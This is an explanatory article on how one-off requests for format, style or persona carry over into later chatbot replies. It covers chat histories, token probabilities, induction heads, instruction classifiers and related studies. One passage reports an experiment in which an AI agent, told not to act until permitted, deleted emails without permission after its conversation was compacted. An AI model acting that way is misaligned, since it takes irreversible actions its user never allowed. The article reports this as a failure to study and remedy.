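# How one-off requests for format, style or persona carry over into later chatbot replies

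## What carryover is and how a chat history makes it possible

People often ask an AI chatbot for an answer in a particular form, such as a bulleted list, a two-sentence summary, a reply in French or the voice of a pirate. They usually want that form only for the answer at hand, but the chatbot may keep using it after the conversation has moved on. Carryover is the influence of such a request on later replies that the user never meant it to cover. It can happen without a saved user profile or any change to the model, because chat software ordinarily gives the model the earlier messages along with each new one.

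Suppose a user who is choosing between two laptops asks a chatbot for a comparison "in bullet points". The chatbot answers with eight bullets on price, weight, battery life and so on. The user then writes that their father died last night, and asks how to tell their manager that they need time off. The chatbot offers one line of condolence followed by six bullets, each opening with a bold phrase such as "tell them early", "name the dates" or "ask about bereavement leave". The advice is sound, but the user wanted bullets to compare two laptops and didn't ask for them in the second message.

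Suppose instead that the second message had been "and the tablet?", about a third device on the shortlist. Bullets would then be welcome, and prose would seem odd because the user could no longer compare the tablet with the laptops line by line. In both versions, the format of one reply carries over to the next. They differ in what the user meant the request to cover, which the user never stated.

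"In bullet points" is a one-off request, meaning a request about form (format, length, tone, language or persona) that the user intends for one reply or one task. A standing instruction applies to all later replies until the user changes it, and is usually marked by words such as "always" or "from now on". A request's scope is the part of the conversation the user meant it to apply to. On the natural reading, "in bullet points" applied to the whole comparison of devices, so a chatbot that uses bullets for the tablet is following the request. The message about the father is outside that scope, so bullets there are carryover. A stricter reader could argue that the request applied only to the first reply, which would make the bullets for the tablet carryover too, even though the user happens to like them.

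### What the model reads before each reply

A language model keeps no running state between messages. Before each reply, the software around it supplies the conversation history (all earlier user messages and model replies) and the new message, and the model reads all of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the programming interface to the Claude models as "stateless", meaning that by default the programmer sends the full history every time. OpenAI also describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and tells developers who manage a conversation by hand to append the model's previous output to the next input.

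Both companies can also store the history on their own servers, so the programmer need send only the new message. The old text is still part of the model's input, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in the chain as input. Providers can save some computing by caching the start of a conversation when it hasn't changed, but the next reply still depends on it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages mostly from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's own replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs the model has called. Other companies often let developers write the system message, typically to set the chatbot's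 general behaviour, and the person typing may never see it.

A chat is "just a sequence of tokens", which are words or pieces of words, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Software converts the list of messages into this single sequence for the model and inserts special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. It usually ends the sequence with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If a programmer leaves that marker out, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

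The reply then comes into being one token at a time. Call the request for a comparison u₁, the bulleted comparison a₁ and the message about the father u₂, and leave aside any system message. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come first in the new reply. The software draws one of them, the model assigns fresh probabilities with that token added to the string, and the cycle repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply made of the tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

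P(t₁ | u₁, a₁, u₂) × P(t₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | u₁, a₁, u₂, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Anything to the right of a bar can change the probability of what is to its left. Every factor has u₁ and a₁ to the right of its bar, even though the user has moved on from laptops. With them in the string, a line may be much more likely to open with a bullet mark. Once the software generates a first bullet, that bullet joins the string and makes a second even more likely, so a small change in probability at the start of a reply can determine the format of the whole reply.

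### Two routes from an old request to a new reply

The chat history contains two pieces of text that could produce the bullets. The first is the phrase "in bullet points" in the user's first message (u₁), which the model may apply to the new message. This is the request route. The second is the bulleted comparison in the assistant's first reply (a₁), which serves as an example of how the assistant answers in this conversation. This is the reply route, and it works through in-context imitation, a model's tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text without any change to its weights. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context pollution" for errors and stylistic artifacts that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. The term describes the reply route when what spreads is a matter of form.

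Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user's message counts as an instruction, which the model should follow unless something of higher rank or a later message overrides it. Assistant messages have no authority. OpenAI issued a new version in October 2026, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compared it with the old one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. By these rules, the bulleted comparison is never a reason to use bullets again. But the rules describe what OpenAI wants from its models. The token probabilities depend on the whole string, whatever rank each part holds, so the comparison can still make bullets more likely.

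The balance between the routes also changes as a chat grows. When the user writes about their father, the history holds one request and one bulleted reply. If the bullets continue, by the time the tenth reply is due the history holds the same request, now far back, and nine bulleted replies, the latest directly above the new message. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, OpenAI truncates it in a way that prioritises the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts are left. This could remove the original request but keep the replies that followed it, leaving only the reply route.

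A programmer can test which route is at work, because the history is just text and the programmer can edit it. Anthropic states outright that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude and that developers may write synthetic ones. For the laptop conversation, this allows a simple set of comparisons:

- Delete "in bullet points" from the first message and leave the bulleted comparison in place. Any extra bullets in the reply about the father now come by the reply route.
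- Restore those words and rewrite the comparison as prose with the same content. Extra bullets now point to the request route.
- Remove both. The bullets that remain are the model's ordinary habit.

The last version is easy to forget, but it matters because a chatbot might well have answered a question about what to tell a manager with a list of tips, whatever came before. Such habits vary from model to model. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes OpenAI's guidance that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more concise by default. And since the software draws each reply at random from the model's probabilities, a single reply to each version proves little. The programmer needs to collect many replies to each and compare how often bullets appear.

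Even then the separation isn't complete. If the user asks for bullets and the assistant answers in prose, the history shows an assistant ignoring its user, and the model may continue that pattern too. For models that reason before they answer, OpenAI also lets developers pass the reasoning from earlier turns on to the next one, and that reasoning could easily include a remark that the user wants bullets. From GPT-6.2 onwards, Search Engine Journal reports, OpenAI's interface drops this reasoning once it detects that someone has edited the earlier history. A programmer who rewrites the laptop comparison as prose may therefore remove the old reasoning as well, without meaning to.

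Telling the two causes apart matters because they need different fixes. If the model has misjudged how much of the chat a request covers, the user can help by writing "just for this comparison", and the developer can train the model to judge scope better. Neither step removes the bulleted reply from the history. If that reply is the cause, the developer has to shorten it, strip its formatting, leave it out of what the model reads next, or train the model to imitate its own earlier replies less. A cruder fix is for the user to open a new chat, which removes both causes but also discards everything else they had explained.

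### Carryover, reversion and relapse

A model can also drop a requested form too early. This is reversion, a return to default habits while a standing instruction is still in force. Suppose the user had begun the laptop conversation with "from now on, answer in plain sentences, no lists". The model writes the comparison and the advice about the manager in prose. Then the user asks what documents a funeral director will need, and the model answers with a bulleted list, even though the user never withdrew the instruction.

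The same sentence can be right or wrong depending on which kind of request preceded it. One Hugging Face example is a system message that sets up a chatbot "who always responds in the style of a pirate". Because of the "always", a reply in ordinary English to the fifth question would be reversion. If a user had instead asked once for an explanation of tides in a pirate's voice, and the fifth question were about a tax form, ordinary English would be correct and "Arr, matey" would be carryover. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in what its models save about a user between chats. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, under the October 2026 *Model Spec* models should not store a request made in one particular setting as a fixed preference unless the user asks them to.

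Relapse is acting on a request that the user has explicitly withdrawn or replaced. After the bulleted condolences, the user might write "please, no more bullet points". The chatbot apologises and answers in paragraphs, but two messages later it uses bullets again. Relapse is harder to excuse than carryover, where the user never says that the request has ended and the model has to infer it.

A single bulleted reply can fit more than one of these descriptions. "No more bullet points" both withdraws the old request and gives a standing instruction for later replies. If the model tends to use lists anyway, an observer can't tell from the reply alone whether the laptop request is affecting it again or the model has returned to its default format. The cause is easier to identify with a pirate voice, because general-purpose chatbots don't talk like pirates by default. If the voice returns after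 the user has dropped it, something in the history almost certainly brought it back.

Because carryover and reversion are opposite errors, a broad fix for one can worsen the other. Suppose a developer responds to complaints about bulleted condolences by adding a system message that tells the model to treat every formatting request as finished after one reply. The bereaved user now gets paragraphs, but so does the user who asked about the tablet, and anyone who wrote "from now on" has to repeat the request at every turn. Deleting old messages causes similar problems when one of them contained a standing instruction. A developer who instead trains the model to hold on to every instruction will see less reversion, but more users who asked for bullets about laptops will also get them in replies about a funeral.

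Making a model more likely to keep a requested form in every chat reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose that in each of 100 chats, the user once asked for a particular form and has since changed the subject. In 70 of them the request was one-off, and in 30 it was a standing instruction. A model that always keeps the form makes 70 carryover errors and no reversion errors. A model that always drops it makes 30 reversion errors and no carryover errors. If the model keeps the form with probability p, whatever the user wrote, the expected number of errors is 70p + 30(1 − p). Raising p adds carryover errors, and lowering it adds reversion errors. The total is smallest when p is zero, but this total gives equal weight to a bulleted reply to a grieving user and a list sent to someone who had asked for prose. The model can reduce both kinds of error only if p varies by chat. It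 should be high when the user wrote "from now on" and low when they asked for a single comparison and then wrote about a death.

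## How a model can tell how long a request was meant to last

Users seldom say how long they want a requested format, style or persona to last. A model deciding whether to keep it must infer this, mostly from how they phrased the request and what they write afterwards, and some of that evidence is easy to misread.

### Cues to scope

Words about duration are the clearest cue. "This time" and "just for this one" limit a request, while "always" and "from now on" extend it. Other phrases set an end point, such as "answer in French until I've finished my homework". Even these words need some interpretation. "Always put the price first", written halfway through a laptop comparison, could apply to every laptop on the list or to every product the user ever asks about.

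When a request doesn't say how long it lasts, it helps to look at what it applies to. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "Summarize this article in 200 words" with "Keep all future answers under 200 words". The first limit stops applying once the summary is written, but the second applies to each new answer. Even without "all future", "Keep your answers under 200 words" sounds like a standing instruction because it concerns the assistant's conduct and uses the plural. "When you give measurements, use metric" also sounds like one, since "when you" describes a situation that will recur.

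A change of topic suggests that the old task is over and that any request attached to it has lapsed, but it is not evidence that a standing instruction has ended. Hong and colleagues built a memory system that chooses which parts of a conversation a model rereads. It keeps standing instructions in a separate store and selects other exchanges by their similarity to the new message. The full system scored 8.18 on a test of how well models follow earlier instructions. Without the separate store, it selected exchanges by topic alone and scored 1.95, well below the 5.76 of an ordinary model that reread everything. A search by topic tends to miss an instruction to start every reply with the letter O when the new message is a question about sport, because the two have little in common.

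Topic changes are also hard to detect. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the user asks for all the characters and locations in a text and then writes "List them in the order they appear". The system scored the earlier exchange as too dissimilar to include, and the model listed the characters but left out the locations. "And the tablet?" could be misjudged in the same way, because it is short and depends on the earlier messages for nearly all its meaning.

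Elapsed time matters because the circumstances behind a request change. Someone who asks for two-sentence answers while changing trains, and returns the next evening with another question on the same subject, is probably no longer in a hurry. But a model can't detect the gap unless the software supplies the time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists the time between messages among the cues its models should consider, yet the message format in the same document has no field for it, so a developer would have to add it as text. The number of messages is a poor substitute, since twenty can pass in ten minutes.

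Repeated requests are harder to interpret. A user who has asked for bullets three times may simply like bullets, and the model could reasonably use them the fourth time without being asked. Or the user may mean each request to cover one reply and have left it out of the fourth message on purpose. Requests across different subjects, such as laptops, a recipe and a train journey, suggest a general preference, while three requests about laptops suggest only that bullets suit that subject. If the user repeats a request right after the model has dropped the format, the model probably dropped it too soon.

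The most informative cue may be the reason a user gives. A request like "Keep it short, I'm about to board" lasts until the flight, while "Keep it short, I have a concussion and can't read for long" lasts for weeks and covers every subject. A reason can also extend a request to things the user didn't mention. Someone who asks for no tables because they use a screen reader presumably doesn't want a diagram made of dashes either.

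### Requests that the cues leave open

A user who writes "shorter, please" after a long reply may want only that reply shortened, or may want shorter replies in general. The model should shorten the last reply in either case, so it doesn't have to decide which the user meant until they ask their next question. Even then, because the request is about length, the model can compromise by writing somewhat less than it otherwise would.

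If a user asks for "a thank-you note to my landlord, in French", only the note should be in French, and a later question in English about tenancy law should get an English answer. But when "in French, please" is the whole message, the user may want either a translation of the last reply or French from then on. A next message in French suggests they want French from then on, but one in English is weak evidence either way, since people learning a language often write in their own and want to read the other.

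Some products are designed with a rule for how long certain requests last. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when a user asks ChatGPT's voice mode to translate between two languages, it keeps translating throughout the conversation until the user tells it to stop or switch. The company's example is a customer and a waiter in a restaurant in Brazil. The request sets up an activity rather than a single reply, and neither person would want to repeat it before each sentence.

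Researchers face the same sort of choice when they label examples. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 instructions meant to last a whole session, including "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs". That is close to the laptop user's "in bullet points", which most readers would take to end with the comparison. The word "only" makes the request stricter but doesn't make it last longer. On its own, the instruction could leave two careful readers disagreeing about how long it lasts, but in most of their tests Wang and colleagues put "For the rest of this session" in front, which removes the doubt.

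### OpenAI's rule for superseded instructions

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model decides which instructions apply by first gathering every one that might be relevant, including those in old user messages. It then discards any that conflict with a higher authority, look like mistakes, or have been superseded by a later message of equal rank. A later message can supersede an instruction by contradicting it, overriding it, or making it irrelevant, for instance by changing the context. When it is hard to tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, as long as that is plausible.

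In the laptop conversation, "and the tablet?" continues the comparison without contradicting the request for bullets or making it irrelevant, so the request still applies and the reply about the tablet should use bullets. The message about the father's death supersedes the request by changing the context, even though it doesn't contradict the request or mention format. The rule therefore gives the natural answer in both versions. In the reply about the father, the old request is no longer a reason to use bullets, but the model can still use them if it would in a new chat.

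The default matters in cases between these two. Suppose the user's next message is "how do I justify spending this much to my partner?" The message is still about the laptop, but it asks for advice on a conversation, and the user might not want a list of talking points. A model that can't tell whether this is a follow-up should assume that it is and keep the bullets. OpenAI's rule therefore allows some carryover but leads to fewer dropped requests. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how bad each error is for the user.

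A request can also implicitly permit something the model avoids by default. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate is implicitly allowing it to swear. The permission presumably lasts only as long as the persona, so a model that drops the accent should also stop swearing.

This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since. The company's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 editions list changes on teenage users, false premises and the model's own limits, and unspecified small edits, but no change to this rule. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy of instructions fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 edition. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the document a "north star" and announce a set of tests to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

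### Two classifiers

Some developers hand the decision to a separate, smaller model. The memory system that Hong and colleagues built passes each user message through a set of rules and a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, which determines whether the message is a "global instruction". If it is, the system puts the message in the separate store, and the main model reads it before every later reply.

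To test the classifier, Hong and colleagues relabelled 418 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of requests with checkable instructions. They judged 38 to be standing instructions and 380 to be ordinary messages or requests tied to one task. The classifier was right 94.0% of the time, but that overstates how well it did, because a program that always answered "no" would have scored 90.9%. It caught 34 of the 38 standing instructions, a recall of 89.5%. It also wrongly flagged 21 of the other 380 messages, so its precision was only 61.8%.

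The 21 false alarms matter most for carryover, because the system would keep showing those messages to the main model before every reply, however far the conversation had moved on. False alarms would also make up a larger share of the stored messages in chats where standing instructions are rarer than the 1 in 11 of this test. If 20 of every 1,000 messages were standing instructions, then at the same error rates the classifier would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 54 other messages, so only a quarter of the stored messages would be standing instructions.

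The classifier's prompt may be part of the problem. Two of its three worked examples are standing instructions, such as "Every answer should end with a joke". The third, the only one with the answer "no", is a plain question about what a poem is. None of the examples is a formatting request for a single task, which is the case most likely to cause confusion.

Hong and colleagues also measured how the two kinds of error affect later replies. The obedience score dropped to about 2.0 when they withheld every standing instruction from the store, but stayed at about 7.7 when they added one ordinary conversational message. They concluded that catching real instructions should come first. That follows if obedience to standing instructions, which the score measures, is all that matters. But they did not check whether a stored one-off request, such as a 200-word limit, shortened later replies that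 should have been long.

Wang and colleagues start instead from a problem with compaction, in which many systems replace a conversation with a summary as it nears the limit of what the model can process. The summaries tend to include the task but omit the user's conditions. In one experiment, an AI agent was asked to suggest which emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

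Their remedy is an extractor, a 9-billion-parameter model that reads each user message as it arrives and keeps a list of standing instructions outside the summary. It keeps an instruction only if that instruction would clearly still hold after the user brought up something unrelated a few messages later. The prompt includes a reminder that most messages contain nothing to keep, and directions to leave out one-off corrections and local formatting requests. The extractor also receives the assistant's previous reply, but only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward".

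The extractor found between 90.3% and 95.1% of the standing instructions that Wang and colleagues had planted in three sets of long conversations, and an average of 96.0% of those about the form of a reply. The summaries alone kept between 1.1% and 11.6%, averaged over several summarising methods. Given two options, the main model chose the one that obeyed the instruction about 54% of the time without the list, barely better than guessing. Adding the list to the summary raised this to between 93.4% and 96.3%.

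These results are good, but they probably cover the easy part of the problem, because by default the study put "For the rest of this session" before each planted instruction. Wang and colleagues also report only how many standing instructions the extractor caught, not how often it kept one-off requests by mistake, so their figures can't be compared with the smaller classifier's 21 false alarms.

When it is unclear whether an earlier instruction still applies, OpenAI wants the model to treat the earlier context as still applying, while the extractor leaves the instruction off its list. These defaults conflict less in practice than they seem to. OpenAI's default is for a model that can still see the old messages and has to interpret them for one reply. The extractor selects instructions to carry forward indefinitely, so one it keeps by mistake affects replies for longer. A request it leaves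 out also stays in the chat until compaction, and the summary may still preserve it.

The extractor's question is limited because it allows for only two durations. "In bullet points" would not still apply to an unrelated question, so the extractor should leave it out, which is right for the message about the father. But if compaction happens just before "and the tablet?", the request may be lost while the comparison is still under way. OpenAI's rule can handle a request that lasts as long as its task. As described, both classifiers only add to their stores, so an instruction stays there even after the user withdraws it.

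### Guessing or asking

If the cues don't show how long a request was meant to last, the model can ask. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models choose between asking and guessing in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using a game in which a speaker gives instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks" just after a step with blue ones. The natural inference is to keep using blue.

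That inference is always correct with one speaker, Pragmatic Pia. With another, Literal Lisa, it is correct for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives 8 complete instructions, and after every structure the model learns what the speaker wanted. A model that uses this feedback should keep relying on everything Lisa states outright but stop filling in what she omits.

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all models from 2025. In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, GPT's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's were 0.1 lower. On complete instructions, the speaker made no difference. GPT's and Gemini's ratings therefore reflected, to some degree, which kind of inference was failing. Gemini also still showed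 mistrust after the speaker changed from Lisa to Pia, a small example of a context influencing behaviour after it has ended.

In the second experiment, the builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. If p is the chance that "same as before" is right, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average and asking earns 5, so guessing is better only when p is above 0.75. With Pia, p is 1, and with Lisa, it is one third. A flawless builder who knew this from the start would ask only Lisa and finish with 340 points. Asking about every incomplete instruction would earn 280, and never asking would earn 240.

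None of the models came close to asking only Lisa questions. Each speaker gave 12 incomplete instructions, and Gemini asked questions on an average of about 11.75 of Pia's and about 12 of Lisa's. Claude's averages were 8.5 and 9.5. GPT asked almost no questions and built only 73.1% of the structures correctly, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude. The human participants who asked any questions did so in 27.5% of trials with Pia and 37.1% with Lisa, even though they got no answers.

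"Same colour as last time" resembles "same format as last time" because both leave out a detail that the listener fills in from the previous step. The experiment shows that these models do this without being told to, and that lower confidence in the inference didn't lead them to ask at the right moments. It doesn't show how often they misjudge a formatting request. The builders got feedback after every turn, which chat users rarely give. A builder also has to pick some colour, while a chatbot can fall back on its usual format. How unwelcome a clarifying question is also varies far more in real conversations. Asking "Would you like bullet points for this too?" is reasonable when the user is asking about a tablet, but insensitive when the user's father has just died.

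### Stating the scope in advance

Users can avoid much of this guesswork by adding a few words to the request:

- "For this answer only, use bullet points."
- "Use bullet points until I've picked a laptop."
- "Make that last reply shorter. The earlier ones were fine."
- "From now on, answer in French even if I write in English."

Some evidence suggests that such wording helps when the user wants a request to last. Wang and colleagues compared instructions with and without "For the rest of this session" and checked how many survived compaction. With the open model gpt-oss-120b writing the summaries, the phrase raised survival from 9.1% to 18.5% under one summarising prompt and from 24.4% to 36.3% under another. Opening with "This is an important constraint:" did slightly better, at 22.0% and 38.3%. Using both phrases together added little, and most of the instructions still disappeared.

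An instruction's position may matter more than its wording. Even with the whole history intact, gpt-oss-120b followed an instruction at the top of a very long conversation only 59% to 71% of the time, again choosing between two options. Without any instruction, it picked the same option 46% to 51% of the time. When the instruction came after a summary, directly before the new question, the model followed it more than 93% of the time. Restating a condition just before it matters is therefore probably worthwhile, though it doesn't guarantee compliance. In the email experiment, repeating "don't act until I tell you to" after compaction cut the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100.

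All these tests concern wording that prolongs a request. To test whether "for this answer only" shortens one, a programmer could add those words to the laptop user's first message, leave the bulleted comparison in place, and count the bullets in many replies about the father. If the added words hardly change the count, the model is probably copying its own earlier reply rather than misreading the request.

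## How models come to imitate their own earlier replies

A model that copies the form of its last reply is misapplying a useful ability, which is to continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually supply the French, even without an instruction to translate. This technique is called few-shot prompting, and it works without changing the model's weights. Researchers noticed the ability in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020. A chat history has the same structure as a few-shot prompt, a series of questions and answers followed by an unanswered question. The model may therefore treat its earlier answers as examples to follow, although nobody chose them as examples.

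### Induction heads

The best-known explanation of this ability comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It is based on attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each new token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and draws mostly on those with the highest weights, which is called "attending" to them. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. If the text contains "A B" and later reaches another A, the head raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are.

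This takes at least two heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of the sequence ABCAB, where the natural next letter is C. A head in an earlier layer first records at each position which letter came just before, so the C is marked as following a B. At the second B, the induction head finds the C by that mark and raises the probability that C comes next.

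The same steps could produce bullets in the laptop conversation. In the bulleted comparison, a hyphen follows each line break. Once the reply about the father contains a line break, an induction head can match it to the earlier ones and make a hyphen more likely. The head might also influence how the reply opens, because the same marker comes before every assistant turn, and a list came soon after the previous one. Olsson and colleagues didn't study chat formatting, so this is only a sketch of what the circuit could do in principle.

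Exact matching wouldn't explain much, because text in a chat rarely repeats word for word. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that similar heads also complete approximate patterns. When the current text resembles an earlier passage, these heads would predict something like what followed that passage. They suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning, which is everything a model learns from its input without a change in weights.

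Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled an attention head. Induction heads formed early in training, just as the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their ability to use earlier text. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

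### What later work confirmed and revised

Some later experiments support the original account. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in Llama-3-8B, blocking only the characteristic attention pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as disabling those heads completely. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads weakened models' tendency to continue a passage the way it had continued earlier in the text. It also harmed their ability to recall lists in order more than removing random heads did.

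There is less support for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function-vector heads, which build a compact internal representation of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Adding that representation to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without any examples. Across 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving function-vector heads in place did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

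They traced much of the disagreement to different measurements. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads mattered more on that measure in most of the models. Many function-vector heads also begin training as induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that both kinds of head help, and that how much a model relies on induction heads varies with its design.

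Formatting could depend on both. Choosing to use a list resembles inferring a task from examples, while continuing with hyphens and bold phrases is the kind of local repetition that induction heads handle well. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a further division between heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy whole words by their meaning. When the exact-copying heads were disabled, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. This shows that a model can carry over a passage's meaning without its wording, but not whether it can carry over a layout without either.

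All this concerns the reply route, but the history also contains the user's request. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would follow a stated rule or copy an example when the two led to different answers. Their prompts defined endings for made-up words: "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The closest example gave "zud-or-um" for one big thing, and the model had to form the word for many big things from the new stem "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the example gives "wug-or-um".

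Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one and three fell in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model favoured, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. Yang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. At first the example influenced its answers more than the requested value did. This reversed somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens into training, long before the model could answer reliably. In another model, suppressing the heads that favoured copying didn't produce correct answers, so weaker imitation alone doesn't make a model better at following rules.

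That result is encouraging for chats in which the user has just stated a format. It is less helpful for carryover, because the message about the father doesn't include a format request. Even a model that always put the latest instruction ahead of earlier examples would have no instruction to write prose.

### A simple odds model

Some arithmetic shows how imitation can build up. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that in a new chat, the odds of bullets in reply to a certain question are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that each bulleted reply already in the history doubles those odds. After n such replies:

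odds = ¼ × 2ⁿ, and probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

After one earlier bulleted reply, the odds that the next reply uses bullets are 2 to 4, a 33% chance. After two, they are 4 to 4, or 50%, and after three, 8 to 4, or 67%. No single reply makes bullets certain, but three are enough to turn them from an occasional choice into the usual one.

Assuming that every reply doubles the odds probably overstates the effect of later replies. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat examples as evidence about which of two patterns a text follows. The log odds of the pattern in the examples start at a value that reflects the model's initial tendency and rise in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. When α is above zero, each example adds less than the one before. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B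 with chats containing up to 128 answers in character, such as a narcissist's replies to yes/no questions. As these answers accumulated, the probability of another answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

Setting α to one half, again only for illustration, and choosing the other values so that the first bulleted reply still doubles the odds gives a much slower rise:

| Earlier bulleted replies | Each one doubles the odds | Each one adds less than the last |
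|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 67% | 45% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 9 | 99% | 67% |

Bullets still become the likelier choice eventually, but it takes more than four replies instead of more than two.

The examples in a few-shot prompt are fixed before the model answers. In a chat, each new reply joins the history and affects the next one, so small chance differences can grow. If each bulleted reply doubles the odds of bullets in the next one, as assumed earlier, and each prose reply halves them, then the first reply after the requested list has a 33% chance of bullets. If it has them, the chance for the following reply rises to 50%. If it is in prose, the chance drops back to 20%. About one chat in six gets bullets both times, and its next reply has a 67% chance of bullets. Just over half get prose both times, and their next reply has an 11% chance. All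 these chats began with the same request and the same model, and they differ only because of random sampling.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this kind of feedback in arithmetic. They gave models a list of words with numerical values. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its value to a running total. They also rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Models erred more often at turn 100 when the history contained more mistakes. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it added the right amount to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the models weren't simply inheriting earlier errors.

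Larger models were no less susceptible. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one. The Qwen3 versions that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks rather than continue the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped them treat each turn afresh. This resistance may not extend to formatting, because a reasoning model can look up the word and add its value again but has no equivalent way to work out whether a bereaved user wants bullet points.

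Imitating its own replies could also lead a model to drop a format the user asked for. In the Google developer forum thread *The Formatting Issues of Gemini 2.5*, RandomGuy complained that the model put a title above its first few answers, as instructed, and then stopped. Someone replied that the model "treats the conversation history as a pattern to follow" and that the pattern sometimes breaks. If so, one reply without a title would become an example for the next. But this is one user's report, and the explanation is untested.

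### Where the odds model fails

Multiplying the odds for each reply is wrong because the replies aren't separate pieces of evidence. The laptop user asked for bullets only once, and the later lists exist partly because of the first, so they add almost nothing new about what the user wants. The user's failure to complain is weak evidence, since plenty of people put up with a layout they dislike. A model that accurately estimated what the user wants would hardly raise the odds after the first list, whereas one that simply continues patterns would raise them each time.

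A change of topic should also weaken the effect, which the illustration can represent with a smaller multiplier. If each earlier list multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, three of them would raise the probability from 20% to only 30%. The starting odds would change too, because models use bullets more often for some kinds of questions than for others. Only an experiment could show how much the multiplier actually shrinks.

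Carryover also varies between forms. Bullets are common, so one bulleted reply is weak evidence that the whole chat should use them. "Arr, matey" hardly ever appears in an ordinary chat, so one pirate reply is strong evidence of a pirate persona and might multiply its odds by hundreds. But those odds are tiny at the start of a chat, and the model alone doesn't establish whether the low starting odds or the strong evidence matters more.

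### Conversational inertia in agents

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for imitation in AI agents on eight tasks, including mazes, household chores in a text-based world, online shopping and Hangman. Each task takes many rounds, and in each round the software describes the situation and the model replies with a thought and an action. "Conversational inertia" is the researchers' term for a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies as if they were examples, even when this isn't working.

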